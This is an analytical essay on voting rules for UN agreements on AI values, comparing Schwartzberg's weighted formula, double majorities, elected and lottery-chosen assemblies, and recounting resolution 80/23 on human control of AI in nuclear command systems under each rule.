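Joseph Schwartzberg, a geographer at the University of Minnesota, wanted a single weight for each state. His formula is

weight = (*P* + *C* + *M*) / 3

where *P* is the state's share of the population of all UN members, *C* is its share of contributions to the UN budget, and *M* is its share of the membership, now 1/193 or 0.518%. The table applies the formula to the UN's assessments for 2025–2027 and population estimates for 2026, assuming that every state pays what it owes.

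| Country | Population (*P*) | Contributions (*C*) | Membership (*M*) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.1% | 20.004% | 0.518% | 12.5% |
| United States | 4.2% | 22.000% | 0.518% | 8.9% |
| India | 17.9% | 1.106% | 0.518% | 6.5% |
| Japan | 1.5% | 6.930% | 0.518% | 3.0% |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.518% | 0.17% |

India would have 38 times Tuvalu's weight, compared with about 400 times under the square-root rule. Tuvalu would still have about 4,200 times as many votes per head as India, down from 158,000 times today.

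The formula responds strongly to economic change. Using 2003 figures, Schwartzberg gave the United States a weight of 9.1% and China 7.7%. China's share of the budget has since risen from 1.5% to 20%.

A state's weight also depends on whether it pays its contributions, because Schwartzberg counted only those that had been paid. Old Dominion University's *Fair and efficient funding* calls the United States the worst laggard and reports that China is also late. If the United States paid nothing and everyone else paid in full, the US weight would fall to 1.6% and China's would rise to 14.4%. Schwartzberg saw this as a useful incentive to pay, but missed payments would be a strange reason for the balance of votes on AI values to change.

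The budget term is the hardest to defend for these agreements. It gives an American nearly six times the weight of an Indian, and paying for the UN's staff and buildings has little to do with knowing how AI should behave or being affected by it. Schwartzberg included the term because he thought powerful states wouldn't let an assembly bind them if its votes were unrelated to power elsewhere, but that reason is much weaker when the text isn't binding.

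Lopez-Claros and colleagues keep the average but replace contributions with a state's share of the world economy, which gives China 12.0%, the United States 8.3% and India 7.9%. They concede that one could call it fundamentally unjust to give the rich a bigger voice. They point out that countries can gain weight through the membership term by splitting up, as Czechoslovakia did in 1993. They regard the whole formula as transitional.

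With averaging, unlike with a double majority, a surplus on one count can make up for a deficit on another. Suppose 40 large countries, with 20.7% of the states, 80% of the people and 90% of the contributions, support a text and everyone else opposes it. Their combined weight is (80 + 90 + 20.7) / 3, or about 64%, so the text passes. It would fail under a double majority because most states oppose it.

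O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, prefer to keep the counts separate. They take their method from Menachem Mendel Krochmal, a seventeenth-century Moravian rabbi who had to settle a dispute over voting in a Jewish community. A proposal needs a majority "by count", with one vote per member, and another "by account", with votes weighted by contribution. They think this method is easier to negotiate when an organisation begins, and that it makes votes more legitimate because it better reflects the status members accept for one another. I find this persuasive for AI value agreements, because anyone can understand and check the claim that "most states and most people supported it", unlike the claim that "64% of the weighted average supported it".

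### A principle, or a bargain between two?

Many combined rules began as bargains. At the American constitutional convention of 1787, delegates from small states threatened to walk out unless each state had an equal vote in one chamber, and the convention agreed to this for the Senate. EU governments also negotiated hard over their thresholds, raising them from half the states and 60% of the people in a 2003 draft constitution to 55% and 65% the next year.

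Proposals for the UN often appeal to bargaining too. Schwartzberg calculated that 158 of the UN's 191 members at the time would lose voting weight under his formula, with their combined share falling from 83% to 38%. He told them that 38% of "something" was much better than 83% of "nothing". Lopez-Claros and colleagues suggest that the membership term makes sense as a way to entice small states to vote for the reform.

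If a combined rule is only a bargain between states, it has little claim to respect beyond the fact that they agreed to it. A state whose bargaining position improved would have no reason not to renegotiate.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas offered something better in *The Crisis of the European Union* (2012). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The people who found a union of states take part in two roles, as future citizens of the union and as citizens of their own states.
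2. As citizens of the union, they want the same say as everyone else in it.
3. As citizens of their states, they want those states to survive, because they have already won rights and freedoms there and rely on the state to protect them.
4. They have reason to accept a constitution only if it respects both roles.
5. Therefore, the union should represent both citizens and states, and neither should be subordinate to the other.

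A rule that counts both states and people is more than a bargain, because each person has interests on both sides of the conflict. An Indian has an interest in India's independence, and a Tuvaluan has an interest in the fair treatment of people everywhere. Each could accept both counts without knowing which country was stronger, so Tuvalu would keep its place even if it had nothing to bargain with.

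In an earlier essay on a constitution for world society, Habermas extended the idea to the UN, suggesting a General Assembly that represented both world citizens and states. He would have limited the world organisation to securing peace and human rights, leaving matters such as economic and environmental policy to negotiation between large powers. Under that division, his assembly would handle a clause against torture by machine, while the large powers would negotiate one on access to computing power.

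I think the argument succeeds in giving a reason for two counts, but it has gaps when we apply it to AI value agreements.

The third step depends on what people's states have done for them. Citizens of a democracy have achievements to protect, but a Burmese dissident has much less reason to want the generals' power preserved. She may still want Myanmar to stay independent without wanting its rulers to have a vote.

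A more practical problem is that a double majority among governments doesn't represent people in both roles. The same ambassador casts one vote, which the UN would count first as one state and then as 1.48 billion people. Destatis' *New method of calculating a qualified majority* connects the EU's rule with the principle of "one citizen - one vote", but ministers cast all the votes in the Council. Habermas's account requires a body in which people act as citizens of the union. The EU has its Parliament, but the UN has no such body.

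The argument also doesn't determine the thresholds, such as whether to require 55% or 50%. It rules out using either "one state, one vote" or pure population weighting alone. It gives no reason to include budget contributions, since paying dues isn't a third role in which everyone takes part. So it favours a double majority over both the Binding Triad and Schwartzberg's average.

### The price of a second majority

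Each added test makes agreement harder. If every state voted by flipping a coin, half of all proposals would win a majority of states, but only about three in ten would win majorities of both states and population. Real votes aren't random, but adding a second test still can't make a proposal more likely to pass.

A text must win both the count of states and the count of people to pass, so opponents can block it by winning either one. If the vote fails, companies go on setting most of the rules for their own AI models, subject to the laws of the countries that host them. A rule designed to be fair to both states and people could therefore benefit a few developers and the US and Chinese governments most.

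The worry is real, but developers don't always gain when an agreement fails. Several signed the Paris Call, and a company that sells worldwide may prefer one common standard to dozens of national ones. How much harder a double majority makes it to pass a text, if at all, also depends on the rule it replaces. A text supported by 110 states with 60% of the world's people would pass if it needed half of the states and half of the people, but it would fail the two-thirds rule that the General Assembly uses for important questions.

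A vote that fails on either states or population can also be informative. Suppose 120 states back a text but governments representing 60% of humanity oppose it. Under the present rule, the Assembly would adopt the text in the world's name. Many governments would ignore it, with a decent argument for doing so. It seems better for the supporters to publish the text as their own position and keep negotiating.

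These replies work only if the thresholds stay low. If a decision needed two thirds of states and two thirds of people, a small minority of either could block almost anything. I would require more than half of each, and borrow the EU's rule that states can block a decision on population grounds only if at least four of them oppose it.

The other common objection is that any exact threshold is arbitrary. Nobody can show that a text supported by 55% of states deserves more respect than one supported by 54%. The same is true of the Charter's two-thirds threshold, voting ages and speed limits. People have to set a threshold somewhere, and it can be fair if they set it before they know which side of it they will be on.

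A threshold of one half is also less arbitrary than other thresholds. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds to a change of vote in the right direction. Requiring simple majorities of both states and people does not treat both options alike, because the status quo wins if the two counts disagree, but it favours the status quo less than a higher threshold on each count would.

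### A parliament beside the General Assembly

If governments can't represent people as world citizens, people could elect representatives who do. The idea of a second UN chamber is as old as the UN itself, according to *World Parliamentary Assembly*. The Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly quotes a proposal by Václav Havel, the Czech president, for two bodies that would make global law together, one similar to the present General Assembly and the other elected directly by the world's population.

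The Global Challenges Foundation's *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* (2018) contains a detailed plan for a second chamber alongside the General Assembly. National parliaments or voters would choose its members. Each country would have at least two seats, and the rest, up to a total of 800, would be distributed in proportion to population. With 193 countries, India would have about 76 seats and Tuvalu two, a ratio of 38 to 1, the same as under Schwartzberg's formula. Laws would usually need a majority of three quarters or four fifths in both chambers. At three quarters, 49 states could block a law in the General Assembly, even with well under 1% of the world's population.

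The General Assembly could create an advisory parliament without amending the UN Charter, because Article 22 lets it set up subsidiary bodies by itself. A parliament with the power to make law would require an amendment. The European Parliament endorsed a UN parliamentary assembly in July 2018 (Deplano 2020, *The parliament of the world?*), but the General Assembly hasn't created one.

Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss argued in *On the Creation of a Global Peoples Assembly* that an elected assembly would undermine the claim that states are bound only by rules they have consented to. Many governments would oppose it for that reason. Countries without free elections would have to send members picked by their rulers or leave their seats empty. An elected chamber would allow the cross-border alliances that block votes prevent, but campaigners in China couldn't join those alliances.

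### Assemblies chosen by lot

The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose ordinary people by lottery rather than election, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and education. The members hear from experts, discuss the question in small groups and make recommendations.

A few experiments have been global or specific to AI. The table includes two company projects, neither of them a full citizens' assembly, that the political theorist Hélène Landemore describes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

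| Exercise | Size | Selection | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Assembly on climate, 2021 | 100 people | Lottery of places weighted by population, then of people living near them | Declaration presented at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, with little visible influence on the talks |
| Meta forum on bullying in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Recruited samples | Advice to Meta |
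| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Recruited sample | Anthropic trained a test model on their principles |
| Belgian citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 people | Lottery with quotas | Advice to the Belgian government |

The Anthropic project had the most direct effect on an AI system, and in some areas the test model was less biased than the standard one. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that the company published for its model Claude in January 2026, with input from the model and some outside experts. OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants in 2023 to test ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

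The follow-up to a citizens' assembly seems to matter more than its size. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, 150 citizens proposed climate measures in 2020 after President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", and the government then weakened or dropped many of them. Both assemblies met for months and heard from experts, but the Irish one was tied to a referendum, whose result politicians couldn't quietly weaken.

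Landemore proposes a three-stage global process on AI. AI systems would first interview hundreds of millions of people and draft a minimal text within months. People from different countries would then discuss the draft online. Finally, national citizens' assemblies and a global one would confirm, amend or replace it. She thinks the result could gain authority slowly, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

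The early stage is fast because it relies on companies that already have about a billion users each, but this reliance is also its main weakness. Those users aren't a fair sample of humanity, and the companies that the text is meant to influence would own the systems that summarised the users' answers. Landemore acknowledges both problems, and cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. Consulting many users also doesn't give them the power to decide. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish wider access to AI from democratic control over it, and point out that the public might use its control to restrict access.

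A lottery is a better way to represent people as world citizens, but it still weights countries by population. A global assembly of 1,000 people would include about 179 Indians and have roughly a 1 in 900 chance of including even one Tuvaluan. This imbalance is the strongest reason to place such an assembly beside a chamber of states instead of letting it decide alone.

For AI value agreements, a global citizens' assembly chosen by lot could represent disagreement within countries, which weighting governments' votes by population can't. Its members have no government instructions to follow and no aid to lose, and Indian members can disagree with their government and with each other. With 1,000 members, the margin of error on a simple question is about three percentage points. With 100, as in the Global Assembly, it is about ten, which is too wide to identify the majority view when opinion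 is closely divided. Members from autocracies would need anonymity, and some might still be afraid to speak.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that letting such assemblies decide would ask everyone else to defer blindly to a few people they didn't choose and can't remove. The members may resemble the public, but they don't answer to it, and after weeks of expert briefings they may no longer think as it does. Her objection seems right against an assembly with a binding vote, but much weaker against one that only advises.

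The General Assembly could try this under Article 22 before the "common understandings" of 2027. An assembly chosen by lot would vote on each clause of the draft and publish its reasons, and governments would have to respond publicly before adopting the text. Tuvalu would keep its equal vote among states. If a government claimed to speak for 1.48 billion people but most of the 179 chosen at random from among them disagreed, it would have to explain why.

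## One UN vote on AI counted under each rule

How much a double majority or a square-root rule would change depends on how governments vote. They have adopted most of their AI texts without a vote, but on 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly held a recorded vote on one that states a value plainly. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a majority of states demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI.

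These systems detect attacks, help leaders plan a response and carry their orders. The Assembly worried that AI could leave people less time to decide and give them false or misleading information. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI won't independently start a decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution isn't legally binding. It was the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks, according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

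The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions and 22 states not voting. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India, Pakistan, Japan and most EU members abstained.

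### The recount

This table counts the same vote in three ways, using UN population estimates for 2025. The weighted figures are approximate.

| | States | Square-root weight | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour (118) | 61% | 58% | 41% |
| Against (9) | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| Abstaining (44) | 23% | 28% | 47% |
| Not voting (22) | 11% | 6% | 3% |

A clear majority of states voted yes, but their governments represent only about two fifths of the world's people. The states that abstained represent more people, mainly because they include India and China. Even if all 22 absent states had voted yes, the supporters would have represented only about 44% of the world's people.

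Whether the text passes depends on how abstentions are counted. The General Assembly leaves them out of the count, while the EU's Council treats an abstention like a no. The next table applies both treatments to each rule and counts states that didn't vote as abstaining.

| What the text needs | Abstentions left out | Abstentions counted against |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of states | Passes (93%) | Passes (61%) |
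| Two thirds of states | Passes (93%) | Fails (61%) |
| 55% of square-root weight | Passes (88%) | Passes (58%) |
| More than half of people | Passes (82%) | Fails (41%) |
| More than half of both states and people | Passes | Fails |
| 55% of states and 65% of people, as in the EU | Passes | Fails |

When abstentions are left out, the text passes easily under all of these rules, because the nine opponents have less than a tenth of the total on any of the three counts. If abstentions count against the text, population weighting defeats it, but equal votes and square-root weights still let it through. A double majority of states and people could therefore pass or fail the text, so anyone who proposes one has to specify how to treat abstentions.

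Most of the proposals for a reformed UN specify this. WFM Canada's rule requires the supporting states to have at least half of the world's people, so resolution 80/23 would fail. It would also fail the Binding Triad's budget test if supporters had to pay more than half of the UN's budget, because the United States, China, Japan and India together pay just over half and none of them voted yes. Even with abstentions left out, it would fail that test because the opponents pay more of the budget than the supporters do.

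Weighting votes by AI capability would also have defeated the text, however the abstentions are treated. The United States hosts about 72% of the computing power for AI, so its vote against the text would have been enough to defeat it. That weighting would also have defeated a broader resolution on military AI that the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The countries that opposed that resolution or abstained have only about 9% of the world's people, so it would almost certainly have passed under any of the other rules. As Klare notes, the United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. If votes were weighted by computing power, a change of government in one country could have reversed the outcome.

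Recounting the vote by affectedness is harder. A nuclear war could kill people almost anywhere, so people's stakes in this text are probably more equal than in most decisions about AI, and weights based on those stakes would be fairly close to population. Weighting by the number of AI users would probably give the text a smaller share of the vote than population weighting does, because most of its supporters are poorer countries, where fewer people use AI.

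### What the abstainers meant

Counting India's abstention as a no would misrepresent its view of the main principle. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India’s Explanation of Vote* (2025) gives the government's position that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. It abstained for other reasons:

- The subject is very complex and needs more discussion, partly because states don't yet share an understanding of the concepts involved.
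- AI could improve nuclear command systems.
- States shouldn't stigmatise a whole technology.

Several other governments had similar objections. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted no because the text didn't reflect AI's potential benefits for these systems, and that China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the text left out other risks and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their systems. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first.

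The principle that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons has much wider support than the resolution. China and the United States affirmed it together in November 2024, under President Biden, and the resolution records similar assurances from France and the United Kingdom. These four countries, India and the resolution's supporters together account for roughly four fifths of humanity. However, the resolution also calls for human oversight of the whole system, including the warnings and analysis that reach leaders before they decide. The principle alone would still be met if a leader made the final choice based on a false alarm from an AI system. The governments that withheld support may have been unwilling to accept the broader demand, so their assurances can't simply count as yes votes.

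Some abstainers supported parts of the text. The same 44 states had abstained when the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on the draft on 31 October. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) also records separate votes on two paragraphs. Pakistan supported the one on AI's technical limitations, such as hallucinations and bias. Japan, Canada and Belgium supported the other, the fourth operative paragraph, which in the adopted text puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. All four then abstained on the text as a whole.

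Leaving abstentions out of the count also has a problem. In the committee, Tuvalu voted yes and India abstained, so the count included Tuvalu's roughly 9,000 people but not India's 1.46 billion. India had an opinion and explained it, so excluding it is harder to justify than excluding a country that abstained because it had no opinion. If the Assembly presents a text as the world's view, it seems misleading to ignore governments that represent nearly half of the world's people and chose not to endorse it.

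One compromise would be a participation requirement: a text would need more weight in favour than against, and the states voting for or against it would have to represent at least half of the world's people. For resolution 80/23 they represent almost exactly half, so population estimates can't settle whether it would pass. This rule also gives opponents a reason to abstain. If the United States had abstained instead of voting no, participation would have dropped to about 46% and the text would have failed despite facing less opposition.

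A minimum level of support avoids this. Denmark uses one for constitutional amendments. In a referendum, yes votes must outnumber no votes and come from at least 40% of the electorate. A no vote can never help a proposal under this rule, so opponents have no reason to avoid voting. If the rule were applied to population, resolution 80/23 would pass with 41%, but the margin is so small that different population estimates might change the result.

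### Alliances and nuclear weapons

Votes in Europe closely followed military alliances. All 32 members of NATO, the Western military alliance, opposed the text or abstained, and they account for 29 of the 44 abstentions. The only EU members that voted yes were Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, which are also the only four outside NATO. So many governments are very unlikely to have reached the same position by thinking about AI independently. The jury theorem's case for equal votes depends on independent judgments, so it gives little support for counting these 32 votes separately.

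The vote also divided states with nuclear weapons from those without them. RSIS points out that none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted yes. The 118 supporters were therefore demanding something they wouldn't have to carry out themselves. The nuclear-armed states could object to this, much as a country with AI companies might object to other countries writing the rules for those companies. The text would have failed in the Security Council because four of the five permanent members opposed it.

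This complaint isn't very strong here. The supporters have no nuclear weapons to control, but they would suffer if someone else's system failed. Human oversight is also a fairly small burden compared with the harm it is meant to prevent, and the nuclear-armed states are free to ignore the demand. But their refusal to support the resolution makes it less likely to change anything, whatever share of states or people backs it.

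### A recount is not a forecast

Governments would have bargained differently under another rule. Mexico led the drafting, together with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Because each state had one vote and abstentions were left out, the drafters did not need India's support. If they had needed the governments of half the world's people, India's support alone would have been enough, raising their share from 41% to about 59%. China's would have raised it by nearly as much. Without either country, they would have needed most of the larger remaining abstainers, such as Pakistan, Japan, Türkiye and Germany.

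The sponsors would probably have tried to meet India's objections. The final text mentions possible benefits of AI for verifying disarmament and reducing risk, but not for nuclear command. Adding a sentence on benefits for nuclear command might have been enough for India, but it might also have weakened the text, since a government could cite those benefits to justify giving AI a larger role. Population weighting would have given India and China much more influence over whether to add it, and smaller sponsors such as Kiribati much less.

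Abstainers might have behaved differently too. Under the Assembly's rule, a government can abstain without blocking a popular text or offending an ally. If abstaining had the same effect as voting no, some of the European governments might have voted yes to avoid blame for defeating a text on human control, while others might have openly opposed it. The recount also treats everyone in a country as agreeing with their government, and no global poll shows how far this is true.

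Resolution 80/23 is also unusual among agreements on AI values. It concerns only the use of AI in nuclear weapons, which only nine governments could carry out, and countries settled their positions on these weapons long before anyone considered adding AI to them. A vote on privacy or on whether AI systems should be honest might divide countries quite differently.

### The vote of November 2026

A more recent vote shows that abstentions can decide the outcome even when every state has one vote. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on the governance of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's own account, gives 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives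 42.

The supporters cast 58% of the yes and no votes but made up only 41% of the UN's members. The draft would therefore fail if it needed half of all member states, whichever abstention count is correct. It would also fail if it needed two-thirds of the yes and no votes, because the 79 yes votes are far fewer than twice the 57 no votes.

Neither report records how India or China voted, so it isn't possible to say how the draft would do under population weighting. Together, the two countries could add up to 35 percentage points to the supporters' share. The draft still has to go to the full Assembly, which will consider it in December, according to Kommersant.

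The dispute seems to have been more about who should discuss AI, and where, than about values. According to Kommersant, the draft calls for protecting human rights throughout the life of AI systems, which is close to what the United States proposed in its own 2024 resolution. This time the United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had properly begun, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Russia replied that the draft didn't duplicate other processes. A no vote from any of these governments is therefore weak evidence of which principles they want AI to respect, and weighting the votes by population wouldn't change that.

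Zambia's reason for abstaining had even less to do with the draft's principles. Zambia said that developing and least developed countries had no secured resources to take part meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue, EconoTimes reports. Counting its abstention as a no would put Zambia on the same side as the United States and Japan, although its complaint was about funding. Zambia already has the same vote as every other state, and changing the voting rule wouldn't fund its delegates.
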